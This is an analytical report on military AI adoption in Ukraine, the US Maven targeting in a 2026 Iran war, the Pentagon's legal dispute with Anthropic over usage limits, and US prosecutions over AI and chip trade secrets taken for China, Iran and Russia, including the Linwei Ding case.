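In Ukraine, the pressure to adopt AI comes mainly from the front line. Both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to steer attack drones, and a drone that loses its link usually misses. So each side has fitted some drones with software that locks onto a target and steers the last stretch without a pilot. When one side changes its jamming, the other has to change its drones. This rivalry is much more immediate than the one between Washington and Beijing, because a unit that falls behind sees the effect in its losses within weeks.

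During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have approved some targets months earlier.

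One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials give several explanations: outdated intelligence about the site, warnings that officers ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, nearly nine months after the war began.

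These explanations are compatible. An old entry in a target list could lead to the same strike with or without AI, but the software might still have contributed by processing the entry so quickly that nobody checked a recent image. An outside investigator would need to know when analysts last checked the site, who proposed it as a target, whether any person or system raised a warning, and how long the approving officer spent reviewing it. The Minab strike is strong evidence that the American targeting process failed, but without those records an investigator would have little basis for judging how much AI contributed.

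The role of Anthropic's Claude models is just as unclear. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted reports that US forces used the company's technology at the start of the war. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Iran's own record in the war mostly involves American technology. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to try to target US naval forces. Clancy and Naugle also mention Iranian drone attacks on data centres. An adversary with no frontier model of its own can apparently still use another country's, or try to destroy the data centres that house such models.

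### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Officials also cite rivalry as a reason to remove restrictions on AI. The best-documented example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because both sides had to submit evidence in court.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records this account as undisputed.

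Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. The limits on these uses were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Pentagon officials answered that the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and that military policy already restricted fully autonomous weapons, so a contract did not need to mention either. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News, "We do have to be prepared for what China is doing," and said the military would never put in writing that it could not defend itself. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute over autonomous weapons grew out of a debate about Golden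 Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. Michael had come to see Anthropic's limits as an irrational obstacle to giving drone swarms more autonomy when rivals like China could do the same.

This argument has some merit, because missile defence can leave very little time for a human decision, and a commander needs to know before a war which software will be available in it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. But Michael's argument about China would defeat almost any written limit, because nobody can rule out that China will one day do what the limit forbids. Amodei cited the same rivals to support his own position. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he spoke of defending the country from "autocratic adversaries like China and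 like Russia", and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first AI company to serve the military in a classified setting.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The war on Iran began the next day. In May, Anthropic's lawyer told a court that the government typically reserves the supply-chain label for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

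Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The entire written rationale for that label was a four-page memo, and government lawyers had backed away from its central claim, that Anthropic kept back-door access to models already in military use. Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) anticipated a government appeal.

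On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that the company had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it, although a developer also influences a model by training it.

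The war with Iran had already helped the government in this court. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation because they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in MeriTalk). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

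Competition with China seems to have played a fairly small part in these decisions. Hegseth's January strategy made "any lawful use" a standard contract term under a heading that attacked "Utopian Idealism", next to a complaint about diversity programmes. The ban also deprived the Pentagon of a model that Hegseth himself had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". A department that cared only about outpacing China would be reluctant to give up such a model, though it might do so to discourage other suppliers from setting terms.

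### Does rivalry drive adoption?

Rivalry clearly affects what armed forces want AI to do. Without the US Navy as a likely opponent, the PLA would have less reason to buy so many tools for finding ships and submarines, and Hicks designed Replicator to counter China's advantage in numbers. Each side also uses the other's purchases to argue for its own policies. Probasco and colleagues cited the PLA's short deadlines as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its own buying, and the PLA's requests for Nvidia chips as evidence that relaxing export controls would help the Chinese military. This is what a security dilemma would look like, with Americans in 2026 treating a Chinese unit's 2024 experiment as a reason to move faster.

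The evidence that rivalry drives the speed of adoption is weaker. Hegseth wrote that commercial innovation was fuelling the race, and his 30-day rule ties the Pentagon to American companies' release dates, whatever the PLA is doing. The PLA also chooses from models that Chinese companies built for civilian customers. Two armed forces that start using language models at about the same time may be reacting to each other or to the arrival of useful models. Comparing them with countries that can buy the same models but have no powerful enemy would help to separate these explanations.

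Battlefield needs, rather than an AI race, explain some military adoption of AI. Ukraine's drones are the clearest case, and Project Maven began as a way to get through a backlog of unwatched video.

The evidence on industry lobbying is mostly circumstantial. AI companies gain from military contracts, and some have close relations with the administration. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that Hegseth chose SpaceX, one of Elon Musk's companies, as the place to announce that the Pentagon would put Musk's Grok model on its networks. This shows access to officials, but it doesn't show that lobbying changed their minds. The industry is also divided. Several trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs in support of Anthropic.

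Bureaucratic interest is easier to document, because Hegseth wrote it into the strategy. The Pentagon's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, reports on them monthly, and helps direct later funding based on how much people use each system. An officer who wants to keep a budget now has a reason to deploy AI even if China makes no further progress. These metrics could also encourage a lot of usage with little military value.

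Both the US and China have rules that slow their adoption of military AI. Before new software can run on a US military network, an official must grant it an "authorisation to operate", which certifies that it is secure enough. According to a summary on CSET's *Reports* page, this process remains a major barrier to getting secure systems to the troops quickly, despite decades of attempted reform. Hegseth's board can waive the Pentagon's own rules but not those made by Congress. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* contrasts the order to move at wartime speed with binding requirements in the 2026 defence authorisation act. In China, many PLA notices exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, including some of the most inventive ones.

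The survival of these rules suggests a limit on how strongly rivalry drives adoption. American officials have worried publicly about Chinese military AI since at least 2022, yet in 2026 they were still trying to speed up the paperwork. They might reply that the danger didn't yet seem urgent, and that a narrower gap or a war would put an end to the rules. Even then, faster adoption might not bring an advantage. Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, also among the CSET summaries, argues that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit unless a country knows how to turn better AI into victory.

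## Court cases over AI secrets taken for China

It is easier to show that competition gives China a reason to want American AI research than to prove that a particular person took some of it for the Chinese state. The most thoroughly tested attempt to prove this is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who worked at Google. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found that he had stolen trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers and had done so to benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge upheld the finding of theft but overturned the finding that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government. Both sides are appealing.

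### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. He helped improve the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI developers use. Google also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and connects thousands of them into a single machine. Ding's job gave him authorised access to documents about both GPUs and TPUs.

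The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorted the material into seven categories. Three concerned TPUs: the chip's internal specifications, the machines Google built around it, and the software that manages them. Two concerned Google's GPU machines and their software, and the last two concerned the SmartNIC, a network card that speeds up traffic between machines. None covered model weights. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

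Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The government argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

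### Two companies and a talent programme

Prosecutors set out Ding's dealings in China in the indictment. The jury's verdict confirms the theft but not every detail of this account.

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Beijing company called Rongshu emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding went to China that October, stayed for five months and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu, which was developing software to speed up machine learning on GPUs.

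By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it while still employed by Google. Zhisuan planned to build a system for managing large clusters of AI chips, which is roughly what Google's software does. A Chinese start-up programme, MiraclePlus, agreed to invest for 7% of the company. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. He also circulated to colleagues a document about Google's computing platform, with the comment "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

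The evidence of a link to the Chinese state dates from late 2023. In November, Ding circulated a presentation that cited the State Council's 2017 AI plan. In December, he prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A Zhisuan memo from that month listed government agencies and universities as possible customers. At trial, prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled bodies develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

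### The trial

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, the first indictment, in March 2024, contained four counts, all for theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded it to fourteen, charging each of the seven categories of trade secrets once as theft and once as economic espionage, which adds the element of foreign benefit.

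Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts because no government had sponsored the theft and he had not disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria refused, since the statute requires neither. He thought the memo about selling to public bodies was enough to send the counts to trial, but he found it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than profit from an opportunity it offered, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

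When the trial opened on 12 January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents were not trade secrets. They said Google had already published much of the technology in patents and had stamped "Confidential" on items as trivial as a cartoon. They also argued that the information had little value without the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes one lawyer comparing the information to "a single puzzle piece".

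The defence's other main argument was that Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect the documents. It said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. In the indictment, prosecutors had described a much tighter system, in which only staff whose work required the secrets could reach them. Wide access inside a company makes its precautions look weaker, but it doesn't automatically end trade secret protection, and Google's employees had all signed confidentiality agreements.

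Expert witnesses for the prosecution testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google over ten years to develop. Prosecutors also matched his uploads to his business activities. One told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). The defence replied that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

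The jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets. On 29 January, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, they convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but the conviction lasted less than seven months.

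### Why the espionage verdict fell

In June, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or give him a new trial. He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Law360). He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding took the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

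To convict Ding on the espionage counts, a jury had to find that he had the Chinese government in mind when he took the files. Prosecutors dated the thefts to between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, but their evidence about state bodies began in September 2023, about five months later. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

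Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes two answers from prosecutors. The first was that a reasonable jury could conclude that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022, because he later did. Juries often rely on later actions as evidence of earlier plans, and often with good reason, but Ding's later search for state customers was weak evidence of his original purpose because he had no company of his own in May 2022 and had an ordinary commercial reason to take the files.

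Prosecutors also argued that the crime had continued into December 2023, when Ding, who was already courting state bodies, downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them, and told prosecutors they had never presented the downloads to the jury as theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial. The statute also covers knowingly possessing a stolen secret, and prosecutors had included possession in the indictment, but they gave those counts the same dates as the thefts. A charge of possession in December 2023 might have avoided the gap.

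Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give secrets to a Chinese official. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown, conclude from the ruling that a defendant's incompetence can undermine proof of intent. Someone without a workable plan for a product is less likely to have planned to deliver it to a government.

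Twelve jurors thought Ding wanted to help Beijing. Chhabria decided that the evidence could not rationally support that conclusion beyond reasonable doubt, but his ruling doesn't establish that Ding didn't want to.

His distinction between helping the Chinese state and making money from it matters for other cases too. The Chinese government funds start-ups, recruits engineers and buys computing services, so nearly any founder of an AI company in China could hope to do business with it. If that hope were enough, prosecutors could treat most thefts for Chinese start-ups as economic espionage. But if they must prove that the thief had the state in mind when taking the files, they will often fail, because a thief may not look for customers until after the theft.

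### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that Google had lost nothing, and cited Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

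The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. If the appeals court decides that a rational jury could have found the necessary intent, it can restore the verdict without a second trial. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The US government has also acted against Ding's business partners through sanctions, which don't require a jury trial. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. It is doubtful that Zhisuan benefited much, given Chhabria's view that Ding never used the files to build anything. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with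 stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### Other prosecutions

Few cases of this kind concern AI as directly as Ding's. Prosecutions over related technologies have ended very differently on the question of a state link.

| Defendant | Technology | Outcome | Link to the Chinese state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple engineer | Self-driving cars | Guilty plea; 120 days | None charged |
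| Chenguang Gong, sensor-chip engineer | Missile detection | Guilty plea; 46 months | Argued at sentencing, not part of the conviction |
| Xu Yanjun, MSS officer | Aircraft engines | Convicted by a jury; 20 years | Proved |
| Fujian Jinhua, chipmaker | Memory chips | Acquitted by a judge | State-owned, but espionage not proved |
| Pangang Group, steel companies | White pigment | Dropped during trial | State-owned, but no verdict |

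Zhang's case is the closest to Ding's in subject. He was leaving Apple's secret car project for the Chinese carmaker XPeng when agents arrested him at San Jose airport in 2018. He was convicted only of theft. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) show that his short sentence followed a reduction the government had requested under a guideline for defendants who help investigators.

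Gong is the missile-detection engineer ODNI uses as its example of an insider. He moved more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices in about four weeks in 2023, over 1,800 of them after accepting a job at one of his employer's main competitors. Between 2014 and 2022, he had repeatedly applied to Chinese talent programmes, pointing out that his proposed chips would be useful in radar and missiles. He wrote in a 2019 email that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for the programmes while working for an American military company. Prosecutors argued that the 2023 theft was the culmination of a long effort to help China's military, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

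That is stronger evidence of a wish to help the Chinese state than anything described in Ding's case, but Gong pleaded guilty to only one count of trade-secret theft, so the court never had to decide whom the files were for. The timing could have been a problem here too, because his known applications ended before he joined the company he stole from. He still received a sentence almost four times as long as Ding's. What he stole may explain much of the difference, since prosecutors said the secrets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and many files carried export-control or official-use markings.

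Only Xu's case has a clearly proven link to Chinese intelligence. He was an officer in the MSS's Jiangsu branch and had handled Ji Chaoqun, the student whom NCSC describes. Because Xu worked for the Chinese government, prosecutors did not have to infer his loyalties from business plans. He cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, who had given a talk at a Chinese university. In 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium expecting to get more of the company's files from the engineer, who was by then cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu and later sent him to the United States. In 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

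State ownership of the company that benefits has not been enough by itself to prove economic espionage, though it should help. Prosecutors accused Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, of conspiring with the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to obtain memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, but a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 after a bench trial. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reported that she announced her decision orally and gave no written reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell which part of the case failed.

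Prosecutors pursued Pangang for fifteen years, accusing the group of obtaining DuPont's secret method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. They dropped the case a few days into a planned month-long trial in July 2026 (Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*) and can't bring it again. Walter Liew, a California businessman who had sold the method to Pangang companies, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014 after a jury convicted him of economic espionage. Unlike Ding, who only hoped to find a state-owned buyer, Liew had contracts with one.

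### Thefts that never reach a court

A trial can establish details that an intelligence warning can't, because defence lawyers can examine the files and question the witnesses. But prosecutors can bring a case only if someone notices the theft, and Google almost failed to notice Ding's in time.

Google used software to monitor transfers out of its network but missed a year of uploads. In early December 2023 it detected a new batch, which Ding had sent to a second account while he was in China. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he were there. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, but he did not mention the earlier files.

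Google found the earlier uploads only around 29 December, after it learned of his pitch at the Beijing conference and searched his network history. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Cases that reach court therefore probably overrepresent careless thieves. Ding advertised his connection with Google to a room full of investors, which a trained intelligence agent would be unlikely to do. For the same reason, the small number of proven links to the MSS is poor evidence that such links are rare, though it is not evidence that they are common. Prosecutors also shape the record by choosing which thefts to charge. If Chhabria's suspicion was right, they may pursue cases involving China that they would leave alone if another country were involved.

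Prosecutors must also be able to bring the accused to court. In 2023 the Justice Department charged another former Apple engineer, Weibao Wang, with stealing self-driving technology. According to prosecutors, he had flown to China in 2018, on the night after agents searched his home. Foreign companies can be hard to bring to court too. Pangang disputed whether prosecutors had properly served it with a summons, which helped prompt a change in the federal rules in 2016, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. An intelligence officer who directs a theft from Nanjing and stays there runs little risk of trial. The FBI could arrange Xu's arrest only because he was willing to travel to Belgium.

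## Court cases over research taken for Iran and Russia

Hackers who stay in their home country are at least as hard to bring to trial as intelligence officers who do the same. The largest American prosecution over stolen university research has 17 Iranian defendants, and there is no public record that any of them has been tried. There are fewer Russian cases. A Dutch court convicted a former chip engineer in 2025 of sending technical files to Russia, and in November 2026 American prosecutors charged a Russian man with spying on the staff of a defence company in Silicon Valley. None of these cases centres on AI research.

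### The Mabna Institute

Gholamreza Rafatnejad and Ehsan Mohammadi founded the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, in about 2013. US prosecutors say it was meant to help Iranian universities and research organisations steal access to foreign scientific resources, and that it hired freelance hackers to do so. In March 2018, prosecutors announced charges against nine people (U.S. Department of Justice, *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*). On 18 August 2026, they unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one, against the same nine and eight others (U.S. Department of Justice, *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, 2026).

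Members of the group allegedly drew up lists of professors, studied their universities' networks and sent the professors phishing emails to get their passwords. They allegedly targeted more than 100,000 accounts and got into about 8,000, then logged in as the professors and copied research and documents to servers outside the United States. They are also alleged to have copied company employees' mailboxes and used password spraying against companies, in which a hacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

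Prosecutors say the institute ran the university campaign for the IRGC and did other work for government bodies, universities and private clients in Iran. It also sold stolen papers to Iranian customers, including public universities, through a website called Megapaper. A second site, Gigapaper, sold the use of professors' hacked logins, which let customers read foreign universities' online libraries directly.

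The resale business makes it harder to say whom the theft was for. A hacking company can serve a military client and also run a sideline, but people who bought library logins from Gigapaper were getting cheap access to journals. Prosecutors did not explain in either announcement why the IRGC wanted the material.

The charges cover computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity theft, and several of the hacking counts allege private financial gain. None of the charges is for economic espionage or theft of trade secrets, so prosecutors could win on every count without proving that the IRGC was a client.

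| Allegation | March 2018 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 9 | 17 |
| Counts | 7 | 14 |
| US universities | 144 | 144 |
| Foreign universities | 176 | 178 |
| Companies | 47 | At least 53, including at least 42 in the US |
| Data taken from universities | About 31.5 terabytes | About 31.5 terabytes |

The university allegations barely changed in eight years. Most of the new material concerns companies, and much of it has little to do with research. Prosecutors link six of the eight new defendants to a hack of the television company HBO, after which one of them, Behzad Mesri, allegedly tried to extort about $6 million in Bitcoin. They also accuse three of the 17 defendants of intrusions that cost companies and at least two government bodies more than $20 million to investigate and repair.

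In 2018 prosecutors called the first nine defendants fugitives. Paganini (2026) judged in *US Indicts 17 Iranians Over Years-Long Cyber Espionage Campaign* that most of the 17 are almost certainly still in Iran and unlikely to face an American court soon. The State Department is offering up to $10 million for information on where five of them are.

The 2018 indictment still had some effect. On the day prosecutors unsealed it, the US Treasury sanctioned the institute and the nine defendants. The FBI had already given foreign police forces details of victims in their countries so the police could warn them, and it told companies which weaknesses the hackers had used.

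### What the haul was worth

Both announcements include a figure of $3.4 billion, which is what American universities spent to procure and access this kind of material over the course of the alleged conspiracy. It does not measure the universities' losses, since they still had their journals after the hackers copied them, and it may overstate Iran's gain, since it includes spending on a great deal of material that no Iranian reader would have paid for.

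Prosecutors date the university campaign from about 2013 to at least December 2017. If the $3.4 billion covers the 144 American victims over those five years, it comes to roughly $4.7 million a year for each university. That looks like a university library's spending on journals and databases. Publishers' lost income would be a better measure of the damage, but prosecutors did not estimate it.

The 31 terabytes are also hard to interpret because prosecutors gave no breakdown of the data. They list academic journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books among the stolen items, from every discipline, including medicine and the social sciences. Judging by that list and by what the two websites sold, most of the data was probably ordinary academic literature. At two megabytes an article, 31.5 terabytes would hold nearly 16 million articles. The pages that Ding took from Google would fill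 a tiny fraction of one terabyte, but they would be worth far more to anyone building an AI data centre.

Some of the allegedly stolen material was probably unpublished. A professor's account may contain drafts, experimental results and letters to colleagues, and prosecutors mention stolen "research" as well as journals. Some of the 8,000 professors, who came from all fields, very likely worked on AI. But neither announcement mentions AI, and the alleged university thefts mostly took place before governments began competing openly over it. If the allegations are true, the case is good evidence that Iranian institutions wanted foreign science in bulk, but it provides very little evidence about whether they were after AI in particular.

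### Processor secrets and a trip to Iran

The other Iranian case involves much more closely guarded material. In February 2026 agents arrested three engineers in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The sisters had worked at Google and then at another technology company, while Khosravi worked at a third. All three companies worked on processors for mobile devices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the three engineers took confidential files about processor security, cryptography and other technologies.

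Prosecutors say Samaneh sent hundreds of Google's files to channels on a messaging platform, each named after one of the three defendants, and that Soroor sent more. The files then spread to the defendants' personal devices and to work devices at their other employers. In August 2023 Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity, and the company cut off her access. She allegedly signed an affidavit stating that she had shared nothing outside Google. She and Khosravi then searched online for how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps them.

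After that, prosecutors say, the couple switched to photographing computer screens and captured hundreds of them over several months. This is slow, but a photograph taken with a private phone doesn't pass through the employer's network, so it avoids the kind of monitoring that had caught Samaneh.

The link to Iran rests mainly on a trip the couple took there in December 2023. The night before they left, Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, which showed his employer's trade secrets. While they were in Iran, the photographs were opened on one of her devices, and Khosravi opened other secret files. They may have meant to show the material to someone, or they may have carried it for their own reasons. Prosecutors did not name any Iranian recipient in the announcement.

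Prosecutors also did not charge economic espionage, and brought the theft counts under section 1832 instead. The obstruction charge, for allegedly covering up the thefts, carries up to twenty years in prison, twice the maximum for each theft count. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, promised to pursue people who steal technology "for improper gain or to benefit countries that wish us ill", but did not specify in that statement which motive he saw in this case.

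Files on the security of phone processors could help a chip designer, or an intelligence service trying to break into phones, but they would be much less useful for training a large AI model. The defendants were due in court on 20 February to settle who would represent them. By early December there were no reports of a plea or a trial, so the accusations remain untested in court.

### The surveillance of a Silicon Valley company

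*U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* (Quinn, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen, on 17 November 2026. The four charges are conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking, and fraud involving identity documents. *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes a scheme to gather information about employees of a technology and defence company. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or breaking into a computer.

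Prosecutors say unidentified people recruited D'iu through the messaging service Telegram, paid him and told him his work was for "the Motherland". He flew from Istanbul to Mexico City in June and crossed the US border illegally. On 3 September he allegedly followed one of the company's employees from its Palo Alto office for nearly 30 miles. She tried to lose him on back roads and in a supermarket car park, but he stopped following her only after she had called the emergency number and driven to a police station.

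In October, FBI agents searched Igor D'iu's home and found about $18,000 in cash and a notebook with ten handwritten addresses, many of them employees' homes. They also found written profiles of the strengths and weaknesses of at least three employees, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026). CBS News reported that his instructions included posing as a food delivery driver to confirm where people lived.

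Two of the alleged instructions come closer to data theft. His handlers told him to photograph employees' laptops in a coffee shop near the office. They also told him to put his own laptop at chosen spots near the company to reach networks and employee information remotely, according to Miller (2026), in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. A hacker on another continent can use a computer within range of an office's wireless network to attack that network. But neither D'iu nor his handlers have so far been publicly accused of taking any research data.

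D'iu may have been preparing a theft, since a list of someone's weaknesses would be useful for recruiting an insider. Intimidation is at least as plausible a motive, because chasing an employee across the Bay Area is unlikely to win her over, and Missakian, whose office is also prosecuting this case, called it an operation to "target and harass" staff because their company helps Ukraine.

The indictment does not name the company but describes it as large and publicly traded, with an office in Palo Alto, according to Euronews' *Alleged Russian agent arrested for spying on Silicon Valley tech firm* (2026). Inquisitr cites a Bloomberg report that it is Palantir, whose software runs the Maven Smart System. If so, the alleged target was an important supplier of military AI. But prosecutors give the company's part in the war as the motive and do not mention any Russian wish to copy its software.

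To convict D'iu as a foreign agent, prosecutors must prove that he agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. An FBI official said the Russian government had recruited and funded him, but the evidence for that is hard to judge from outside. *Criminal Complaint* (Wong, 2026), the affidavit behind his arrest, relies partly on a pattern of Russian services using criminals and other "disposable agents" so that Moscow can deny involvement. It gives the example of a Mexican citizen who went to Miami in February 2020 to note an American's number plate and parking place for someone he believed to be a Russian official. This pattern makes the accusation more plausible, but a court will want to know who was sending D'iu the messages. The authorities arrested him on 30 October, and his next hearing was due on 24 November.

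### The Dutch chip engineer

German Aksenov, a Russian engineer, worked in the semiconductor industry from 2015 to 2024. His employers included two Dutch companies, NXP, which makes chips, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. On 10 July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced him to three years in prison for computer intrusion and illegally giving technical assistance to Russia, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025).

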